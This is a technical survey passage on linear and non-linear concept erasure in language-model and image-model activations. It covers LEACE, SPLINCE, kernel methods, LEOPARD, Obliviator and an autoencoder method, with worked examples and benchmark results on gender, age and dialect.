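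The group means are equal exactly when the activations and the labels have zero covariance. A matrix therefore erases the attribute linearly if and only if it sends every difference between group means to zero. SAL does this when it deletes enough directions, and so does deleting the mean difference. Both methods already achieved perfect linear erasure, although their inventors had not proved it.

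Many matrices meet the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. It takes the activations and their labels, and computes the overall mean μ, the covariance of the activations, and their covariance with the labels. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ from the activation x.
2. Multiply by W, which "whitens" the data: afterwards every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
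3. Apply Q, which keeps only the part that lies along the whitened differences between group means.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original activation.

For two groups LEACE removes one direction, and for 18 groups at most 17.

### A worked example

Take the two groups from before, with means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) and variances of 4 and 1. Call the first mean m. The overall mean is zero, and the formula reduces to

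r(x) = x − c(x)m,

where c(x) is a weighted sum ax₁ + bx₂ of the activation's two numbers. To move both group means to zero, c must equal 1 at m, so a + 0.5b must equal 1. Any weights that satisfy this equation erase the attribute linearly, but some of them move the activations further than others.

| Method | c(x) | (3, 0.5) becomes | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ | (0.4, −0.8) | 4.65 |
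| LEACE | 0.5x₁ + x₂ | (1, −0.5) | 3.75 |

For the activation (3, 0.5), LEACE computes c = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and subtracts 2 × (1, 0.5). Orthogonal projection computes c = 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 and subtracts 2.6 × (1, 0.5). LEACE gives the first number less weight than orthogonal projection does because that number varies widely within both groups, so a value of 3 is weak evidence of group membership.

The expected squared change is the average of c² times 1.25, the squared length of m. For LEACE, c has a within-group variance of 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2 and a group mean of 1 or −1, so the average of c² is 2 + 1 = 3 and the expected squared change is 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. For orthogonal projection, the within-group variance is 0.64 × 4 + 0.16 × 1 = 2.72, so the average of c² is 2.72 + 1 = 3.72 and the expected squared change is 3.72 × 1.25 = 4.65.

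An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, but LEACE can change the points less by using a different line. This is possible because erasure requires only that the difference between the means disappear. The paper proves that, among all linear maps with a constant added that remove this difference, LEACE makes the smallest expected squared change, however one weights the dimensions.

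### Gender in BERT's biographies

When the LEACE researchers repeated the biography test, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance and ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

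When they refitted the profession classifier to the erased activations, however, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. The refitted figure is the fairer one to compare with the other methods, whose authors also retrained their classifiers. All of these results use BERT and biographies from the same source, but the starting gaps differ, so small differences between methods mean little:

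| Method | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, 300 rounds | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| SAL, two directions | 80% → 78% | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The gap can return because it is measured between men and women in the same profession, while LEACE equalises their means over the whole dataset. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and the numbers are reversed for 100 men. If a linear score were 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons regardless of gender, women would average 0.8 and men 0.2. To equalise these averages while keeping the one-point difference between professions, women must score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession. Equalising the overall means therefore creates or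 preserves a gender difference among nurses, which a classifier can use.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict arises whenever the attribute is associated with the task. No method can then equalise the group means both overall and within every task class without removing all linear information about the task. This includes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that protects task information. The paper also reports the effect in chest X-rays, where most patients with a chest tube also had a collapsed lung. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

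Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem in 2020. In their biography test, each round of INLP trained its gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. This probably explains part of INLP's large effect on the gap, though its 300 rounds also removed a lot of other information.

### Scrubbing every layer

The biography tests erase gender from one activation, just before a classifier uses it. The LEACE paper also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer to stop a language model from using a concept anywhere. Erasing a concept at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so erasers fitted separately to the original model would not work. Scrubbing instead fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the layer on the erased activations, fits the next eraser to the result, and so on to the last layer.

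The researchers tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. For each family, they used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 after scrubbing with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect. The researchers concluded that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech, and that SAL does more unintended damage.

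LEACE also seems to harm the model beyond removing the target concept. When it was used to erase part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by their frequencies alone. Losing only the knowledge of parts of speech should not make a model worse than that baseline. Perhaps the later layers received activations unlike those in training.

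LEACE can also make activations longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example, it sends (0, 2) to (−2, 1), increasing the length from 2 to about 2.24. Over many layers, this growth sometimes became so large that the model's calculations failed. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have risen.

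Experiments on which information a model uses are also more reliable with smaller edits. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions to try to erase 18 parts of speech, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. A researcher using INLP alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT relies on part-of-speech information.

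Scrubbing has since worked well on syntax in small translation models. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that new linear probes recovered the erased syntactic relations with at most 9.7% accuracy, while word-for-word translation became only slightly worse.

### Why labels are awkward for generative models

LEACE is easiest to use when each text has one vector and one label, as in the biography tests. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), the vectors of Swiss court summaries in French and German formed two clusters by language until LEACE merged them. Parts of speech, by contrast, suit concept scrubbing because every token has its own label.

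A user's age is a property of a person, but a generative model computes each token's activation from only the text so far. In the message "Could my granddaughter drive me to the clinic? I am 71," the activation for "Could" contains no information about the user's age, "granddaughter" hints at it, and "71" states it. If researchers label only the tokens that state an age, the eraser may miss the hints. If they label every token "old", they include activations that don't carry the attribute. "Granddaughter" also refers to someone young and female, so a label for the word would conflict with a label for the user.

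An eraser fitted to all tokens pooled together can make the pooled means equal and still leave the attribute in place. Suppose the mean representations of older and younger users differ by (1, 0) at tokens for numbers and by (0, 1) at tokens for family members, and both kinds of token are equally common. The pooled difference is (0.5, 0.5). Deleting that direction with an orthogonal projection leaves a difference of (0.5, −0.5) at number tokens and (−0.5, 0.5) at family tokens. These differences average to zero, but age can still be predicted from either kind of token. LEACE would give different numbers but has the same problem. Researchers could fit a separate eraser for each kind of token, but they would need labelled examples of each.

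Another option is to average the activations across a whole text. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, applied LEACE to these averages in three models fine-tuned for classification. This suits a classifier that uses the average, but a model that generates text uses each token's activations.

*LIBERTy* also applied LEACE only to symptoms of disease, which a patient can lack. It considered erasure ill-defined for gender, because the alternative to one gender is another gender rather than none. LEACE's theorem doesn't depend on this distinction, but the worry is reasonable for text generation, because the midpoint between the average activations for men and women may not resemble the activation for a person of unknown gender. Affine concept editing, a later method, lets researchers choose a different reference point.

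### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee covers the data used to fit it. On that data, a fully trained linear probe will perform at chance by construction, so such a test can't show whether the erasure works on new data, as He and colleagues point out. When the original difference between groups is strong, the squared difference that remains on new data is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. For GPT-OSS 20B's 2,880 dimensions and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 2,500 messages, d/n would be above 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 288,000 messages. More data of the same kind would not help if the new texts came from a different source, such as users who reveal their race through dialect instead of stating it.

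A linear rule can also predict the group better than chance even when the group means are equal. Suppose a score takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both means are zero, so a linear classifier trained with a standard loss would learn to ignore the score. But guessing the group from the score's sign would be right four times out of six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss rather than accuracy.

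Later layers may rebuild an attribute that was erased from a single layer. Attention can bring it back from other tokens, and an MLP can turn non-linear information into a new linear direction. Something similar can happen when a simple classifier is applied to erased activations. Converting the classifier's scores into probabilities is a non-linear step, and *LEACE* notes that a second classifier can sometimes recover the erased attribute from those probabilities. Scrubbing every layer removes each new linear copy before it reaches the next layer, but non-linear information can still pass through. *LEACE* also raises the question of whether a model trained with scrubbing in place would learn to store the attribute non-linearly.

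The guarantee also doesn't cover a model's behaviour. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE in 2022 to a version of BERT fine-tuned to recognise professions, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap between genders in the true-positive rate for professions only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. There is less evidence about generated text. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports that LEACE made seven targets harder for new linear probes to predict in three language models, but the researchers did not generate any responses after erasure.

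The guarantee does not apply to non-linear classifiers. In one comparison from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE reduced a non-linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a protected attribute only from 88.0% to 84.5%, where chance is 50%. Kernel versions of these methods and adversarial training both try to remove the remaining information.

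## What non-linear classifiers recover after linear erasure

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In one group, half of the activations are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1). In the other group, half are (1, −1) and half are (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE, which equalises group means, leaves every activation unchanged. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, so a classifier that multiplies them can always identify the group.

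A linear map can still hide the groups in this example if it deletes the right direction. Deleting the second number leaves each group with equal shares of 1 and −1, so no classifier of any kind can tell the groups apart. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead moves the first group to (0, 0) and leaves the second where it was, so the groups remain perfectly separable. The group means are equal in both cases, so choosing the right deletion requires comparing whole distributions. Even the right deletion removes half of the numbers in the activation.

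### Gender in word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found that words with male and female associations still formed separate clusters after researchers had projected out the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a sign that some gender information survived. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, describe this as bias that the projection hides but does not fully remove.

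Clusters alone don't show that the surviving information is non-linear, because projecting out one hand-picked direction also leaves plenty of linear information. A better test removes the linear information first. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, did this for GloVe words with male or female associations. Afterwards a new linear classifier guessed the association with 54% accuracy, but a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% and the best kernel classifiers reached 98%. (The paper's introduction puts the kernel figure at over 99%, slightly above anything in its results for linear erasure.)

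A kernel classifier computes many new features from an activation and then applies a linear rule to them. With a degree-2 polynomial kernel, the features include products of pairs of numbers in the activation, so the two groups in the example above differ along a direction in the feature space. Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to delete one direction from that space. Doing this exactly would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated each word's features with 1,024 numbers.

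A neural network then learns to turn the altered features back into an ordinary vector, though an exact conversion isn't always possible. In the example, the features include the two squares, which are 1 for every point, and the product. Erasure sets the product to 0 but leaves both squares at 1, and no pair of numbers has those features.

The erased vectors usually resisted a classifier with the same kernel and the same settings, but little else. Guessing would be right about half the time:

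| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Same kernel, other settings | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Combining several kernels did not help. A different kernel, or the same one with different settings, computes different features, and a classifier can recover gender from many of them. The paper therefore called protection against varied non-linear classifiers an open problem.

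### Learning the eraser with a neural network

Iskander and colleagues replaced the fixed kernel with a small neural network. Their method, IGBP (iterative gradient-based projection), trains a network whose score f(x) is positive for one group and negative for the other, and then moves each activation to

x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the step moves the activation towards the boundary where the score is zero. For a linear classifier, the formula is the same projection that INLP uses. Like INLP, IGBP works in rounds.

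On the GloVe words, a kernel classifier recovered gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP, 92.5% after R-LACE and 96.2% after kernel erasure. On the BERT biographies, IGBP reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%.

An accuracy of 70% is still far above chance, and the product example suggests why. If the classifier's score is the product of the two numbers, one step moves (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). The score's magnitude shrinks from 1 to 0.25, but the groups are as separable as before. IGBP's networks compute more complicated scores, but moving activations towards one classifier's boundary does not necessarily give the two groups the same distribution.

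Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, tried to make the groups fill the same region of activation space. Their method, KRaM, uses a measure of volume from information theory. For n activations of d numbers each, written as the rows of a matrix Z, the volume is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ),

which reflects how many bits it takes to store the activations with an error of about ε. KRaM also computes a second volume, R(Z|K), in which only pairs of activations from the same group count. It then trains a neural network to transform the activations so as to maximise

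R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

where b is the original volume. The first term pushes members of the same group apart, and the second keeps the total volume roughly constant. If the total could grow freely, each group might spread out but stay on its own side of a boundary. If it shrank, all the activations would collapse together and lose other information too.

K can also hold graded similarities between labels, so KRaM can erase a continuous attribute without first dividing it into brackets. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that its reimplementation of KRaM reduced gender accuracy on the BERT biographies to 56.4%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. But profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 51.4%, a far greater loss than with IGBP.

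### LEOPARD: a projection that matches distributions

The same paper introduced LEOPARD, which returns to projections but chooses them by comparing whole distributions. It measures the difference between two groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a similarity k that shrinks as two activations move apart,

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups.

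With a Gaussian similarity, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the product example, deleting the second number makes MMD zero, but deleting the direction (1, 1) does not.

The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. LEOPARD then works as follows:

1. Start with a matrix U whose r columns keep the first r dimensions of an activation.
2. Project a large batch of activations with P = UUᵀ and compute MMD² between the groups.
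3. Adjust U by gradient descent to reduce MMD² + γ‖UᵀU − I‖², and repeat from step 2. The second term keeps P close to a true projection.
4. After training, replace P with the nearest true projection of rank r.

In practice MMD was slow to remove strong linear differences, so a second, "cascaded" version first applies a form of LEACE and then runs these steps on what remains. This version erased more at any given r.

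BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. When cascaded LEOPARD kept 150 of them, a neural network predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. A user who wants fairer classifiers but doesn't need complete erasure can keep more dimensions. With 250, profession accuracy was 70.1% and the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.156 to 0.106. The correlation between each profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

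LEOPARD did less well on tweets in African American and Standard American English. It had to cut the activations to 15 dimensions to reduce dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2%, which also lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. KRaM reduced dialect accuracy further, to 53.7%, and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. A projection can only delete dimensions, so if dialect is encoded non-linearly across many of them, removing it also removes a lot of other information.

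### Obliviator: erasing in rounds

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that kernel erasure protects only against linear classifiers in one feature space. Their method, Obliviator, changes the activation itself until no smooth function of it correlates with the attribute. To measure this, it uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n examples as

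HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K holds the similarity between every pair of activations, L holds the similarity between every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. With a suitable kernel, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the activations and labels are independent, in which case no classifier can predict the labels from the activations better than by guessing.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps. First, a small neural network learns to transform the activations so that their HSIC with the attribute falls, while their HSIC with the original activations and with the round's input stays high. If labels for the downstream task are available, the network also learns to keep the activations' HSIC with those labels high. Second, Obliviator solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the transformed activations that vary strongly with the information worth keeping and have no covariance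 with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the second step or further rounds, accuracy at predicting gender stopped falling before it reached chance.

Obliviator works gradually, so it is possible to see how the difficulty of erasure changes along the way. On the BERT biographies, without profession labels, reducing the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds. Going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, about two-thirds of the total time.

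The drop in task accuracy also depends on the data. In one test on tweets, Akbari and colleagues erased dialect until a classifier could predict it with only 55% accuracy. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When African American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

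Akbari and colleagues also found that neural-network probes can miss information that erasure leaves behind. In one trial, the probes did no better than guessing after erasure, but a kernel classifier recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. When the researchers compressed the same activations into fewer dimensions, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier, so the information had survived and the networks had failed to learn it from the uncompressed activations. For their main results, the researchers therefore trained three neural networks and seven kernel classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. That accuracy is still a lower bound on how well the attribute can be recovered, since another classifier might do better.

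### An autoencoder with a conditional guarantee

The newest method, from October 2026, trains two small neural networks together. In Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, an encoder e turns an activation x into a code z of 512 numbers. A decoder d then reconstructs x from z and the group label c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c).

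The decoder receives the group label separately, so the code only needs to contain the remaining information. In the product example, the code could be the first number alone. To get the second number, the decoder would copy the first number for the first group and reverse its sign for the second group. The same decoder can also convert an activation from one group to the other. Given the code for (1, 1) and the label of the second group, it returns (1, −1).

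The method comes with a guarantee under four conditions:

- Each activation is determined by the group and some other information, and different combinations always give different activations.
- The other information is statistically independent of the group.
- The decoder reconstructs every activation exactly.
- The code is independent of the group in the whole population as well as in the training sample.

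If all four conditions hold, the code retains all the information in the activation except the group. In the product example, an activation holds two bits, one of which is the group, and the code keeps the other. The fourth condition alone means that no classifier can predict the group from the code, so the theorem's contribution is to show that erasing the group need not remove any other information. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will satisfy the conditions.

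The second condition fails for the biographies because gender and profession are correlated. Simai and colleagues simulated such a correlation and found that their method still hid the group but gradually lost the information correlated with it.

The fourth condition fails too, at least on tweets. Simai and colleagues ran a statistical test of independence between the code and dialect on 20 separate samples, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected a dependence. With 5,000 per sample, it detected one in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and in 10 of 20 from another. The method therefore did not erase dialect completely, but the remaining dependence is weak, since 1,000 tweets were enough for the test to detect dependence in the original BERT activations every time.

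### What non-linear erasure costs

All of these methods have results on BERT activations for the biographies, where a classifier initially predicts gender with about 99% accuracy and profession with about 80%. The figures for KRaM and LEOPARD come from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, and those for Obliviator and the autoencoder from Simai and colleagues:

| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure |
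|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The autoencoder has the best balance near chance, but this ranking needs some caution because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Simai and colleagues also looked for leakage with larger neural networks than is usual in this field, so the gender figures for KRaM and LEOPARD might be higher under their test.

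With the autoencoder, too, removing the last traces of gender makes profession harder to predict. Between 200 and 500 passes through the training data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%.

Some of the loss may come from how a particular model arranges its information. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and with profession labels, Akbari and colleagues erased gender almost completely and reported only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They took this as a sign that the loss does not simply reflect a real-world link between gender and profession. However, in the comparison by Simai and colleagues, Obliviator's profession accuracy on DeepSeek's activations was at most about 70% once gender accuracy was near chance, down from 84.8% before erasure. The autoencoder reached 76.3%. Both losses are much larger than the roughly two points lost with LEACE on BERT.

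### Does the model use what a strong classifier recovers?

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on what will use the erased activations. If an employer trains a neural network on them to sort job applications, the network may well learn something like the product rule, so non-linear leakage matters directly. But when a language model continues from its own erased activations, its weights are already fixed. The leakage affects its answers only if those weights happen to compute the relevant function, which a new classifier's 97% accuracy does not show.

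In the kernel study, Ravfogel and colleagues measured bias by testing whether male names were closer than female names to words for scientific fields, relative to artistic ones. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 whether the erasure was linear or non-linear. This is weak evidence that the non-linear information is harmless, because the score compares average cosine similarities. These depend on the average direction of each set of names, so the score could hardly detect a non-linear difference.

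Results from profession classifiers suggest the opposite. On the BERT biographies, IGBP reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.156 to 0.099, while R-LACE reduced it only to 0.135. The classifiers may have been relying on non-linear gender information that R-LACE left behind. Another possible explanation is that IGBP happened to remove more of the linear differences between men and women within the same profession, which equalising the overall means does not remove.

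The most direct evidence comes from Simai and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2-7B. They gave the model biographies followed by a cue to continue, and changed its final activation to resemble that of the opposite gender. They then checked whether words for the new gender had become more likely than words for the original one, and trained new probes to recover the original gender from the changed activations:

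| Change to the activation | New gender more likely | Original gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Match the group means | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Add a fixed vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Match means and covariances | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Autoencoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The first three methods usually changed the model's preferred gender, but they made the original gender easier to recover, possibly because the change depended on the original gender and so left a trace of it. Either way, a probe can recover information almost perfectly even when that information doesn't determine the next word.

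Once the model has computed its final activation, it only compares that activation with each word's vector and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The comparison is linear, so purely non-linear information cannot affect the scores. But at earlier layers, the activation still has to pass through attention and MLPs, which are non-linear and could use that information.

One possible defense of linear erasure is that those layers also use information mostly linearly. They start with weighted sums, and before erasure, linear probes usually did about as well as non-linear ones. If training encoded most of the useful information about gender linearly, the model may have gained little from learning to use the rest.

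But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that most modern architectures are non-linear, so hiding an attribute from linear networks is not enough. In the product example, an MLP with two neurons can recover the attribute. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, the other computes −x₁ − x₂, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The sum of their outputs is 2 for the first group and 0 for the second. A single MLP can therefore turn a purely non-linear difference into a difference along a direction. Attention can combine numbers in a similar way, because its weights depend on products of weighted sums.

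A trained model may not do this, even though a layer could. We could test this directly by altering only the non-linear information at a middle layer and checking whether the model's answers change. In the product example, we would move (1, 1) to (1, −1) and (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), which changes the group of each activation but leaves the group mean at (0, 0). An autoencoder could make such changes in a real model, but Simai and colleagues changed only final activations in their text-generation experiments. They explain that when they intervene earlier, attention to unchanged tokens partly undoes the change.

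Reconstruction errors are another obstacle. When Simai and colleagues replaced Llama's final activation with the decoder's output at every generated token, perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97. It rose only to 2.46 when they instead added the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two genders to the original activation. But this method keeps the rest of the original activation, including anything the autoencoder failed to capture, so it is better suited to changing a model's output than to erasing an attribute.

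## When an attribute is mixed with other information

Erasing gender from the BERT biographies usually made professions harder to predict as well. Such losses are a sign of entanglement, which can take three forms:

- The attribute correlates with a useful fact, as age does with retirement.
- The same features or neurons serve both the attribute and something else.
- The attribute is spread over many features, and none of them represents it alone.

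Correlation comes from the people the data describe, so rearranging the model's activations cannot remove it. Sharing and spread depend on how a model arranges its information, so they may differ between models. The literature often calls all three "entanglement". For example, *Disentangling Biased Representations* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes social bias to entangled representations of demographic and task-related attributes.

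### The limit that correlation sets

Suppose 40 of 50 older people are retired, and 10 of 50 younger people are. If we guess that every retired person is older and everyone else is younger, we will be right about 40 people in each age group, or 80% of the total. So if we can tell from a representation exactly who is retired, we can also predict age group with at least 80% accuracy, whatever the representation's geometry.

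In the same example, erasing age completely limits how accurately any rule can guess retirement. The rule must label the same share of both age groups as retired, because nothing in the representation distinguishes them. Suppose it labels 25 people in each group. At best, it misses 15 of the 40 retired older people and wrongly labels 15 younger people as retired, so it is right about 70 people out of 100. No other share gives fewer than 30 errors, so accuracy on retirement can't exceed 70% once age is erased.

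He et al. use the term "conditional leakage" for what a representation reveals about an attribute beyond what a correlated fact already reveals. In the retirement example, a representation has conditional leakage if a classifier can use it to tell older retirees from younger ones more accurately than by always guessing "older". A method could aim to remove only this leakage and leave the information about age that retirement status reveals.

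### SPLINCE: erasing one thing while protecting another

LEACE protects other information only indirectly, by changing activations as little as possible. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add explicit protection for a chosen fact. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), finds the matrix P that changes the centred activations x least while meeting two conditions:

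P · Cov(x, attribute) = 0

P · Cov(x, task) = Cov(x, task)

The first condition, the usual one for linear erasure, makes the group means equal. The second keeps the difference between the task classes, such as retired and non-retired people, unchanged. No matrix can meet both conditions if the difference between the group means points in the same direction as the difference between the task classes.

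Suppose each activation has two uncorrelated numbers, (a, b), each with a variance of 1. The age groups differ along (1, 0), and retired and non-retired people differ along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE turns (a, b) into (0, b), which removes the age difference but also shrinks the retirement difference to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE turns (a, b) into (0.75b, b), which removes the age difference and leaves the retirement difference unchanged. But SPLINCE changes the activations more, with an expected squared change of 1.56 instead of 1.

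Only b is left after either method. SPLINCE copies part of it into the first position, but the copy adds no information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if we retrain a linear classifier without penalising large weights, every eraser that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions. SPLINCE can help only when we penalise large weights or when the later weights are fixed, as they are inside a language model.

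To test SPLINCE with a penalty, Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to separate professors' biographies from others, and varied how strongly the job was associated with gender. In the most skewed training data, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. On this data, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance between activations and profession, and SAL kept 0.1%. Classifiers trained after SPLINCE were more accurate on test data without the association. On the full set of 28 professions, where the association with gender is weaker, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable after retraining. All three left accuracy at about 81.5% and reduced the true-positive-rate gap only from 14.2 to about 13 points.

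In the language-model experiment, Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual gender. Each of 320 professions had a stereotype score, which was high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which was high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A multiplier of 1 means the score has no effect.

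| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept a larger effect of factual gender than LEACE did. But preserving a covariance in the activations evidently does not preserve the model's behaviour, because with SPLINCE the effect of factual gender rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the effect rose to 78.17, five times its original size.

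They also tested WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two professions. When they edited only the last layer, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods did in two of three models. Accuracy with SPLINCE fell as they edited more layers, perhaps because the method must preserve information about 40 professions at once.

### How protecting the task brings the attribute back

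SPLINCE doesn't avoid the problem that LEACE had with nurses and surgeons, where equalising the overall averages left a gender difference within each profession. Suppose a linear score measures retirement. SPLINCE keeps a one-point difference between the average scores of retired and non-retired people, and gives older and younger people the same average. With the 100 people from before, these scores meet both requirements:

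| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| Not retired | −0.94 | 0 |

Both age groups have an average score of 0.31, but among people with the same retirement status, older people score 0.94 points lower than younger ones. Other scores could meet the requirements, but the age differences among retired and non-retired people would always average −0.94. A classifier given only the activations gets no linear information about age, but one that is also given retirement status can use the difference to predict age.

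He et al. proved that this conflict is unavoidable and tested its consequences on image embeddings, which are activations from models that process pictures. Their theorem applies equally to text, but the amounts of leakage they measured may not.

Their main dataset contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. The table gives AUCs for one of the three image models, RAD-DINO:

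| What a classifier predicts | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube from the embedding among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the embedding contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, because a classifier using only the embedding predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would.

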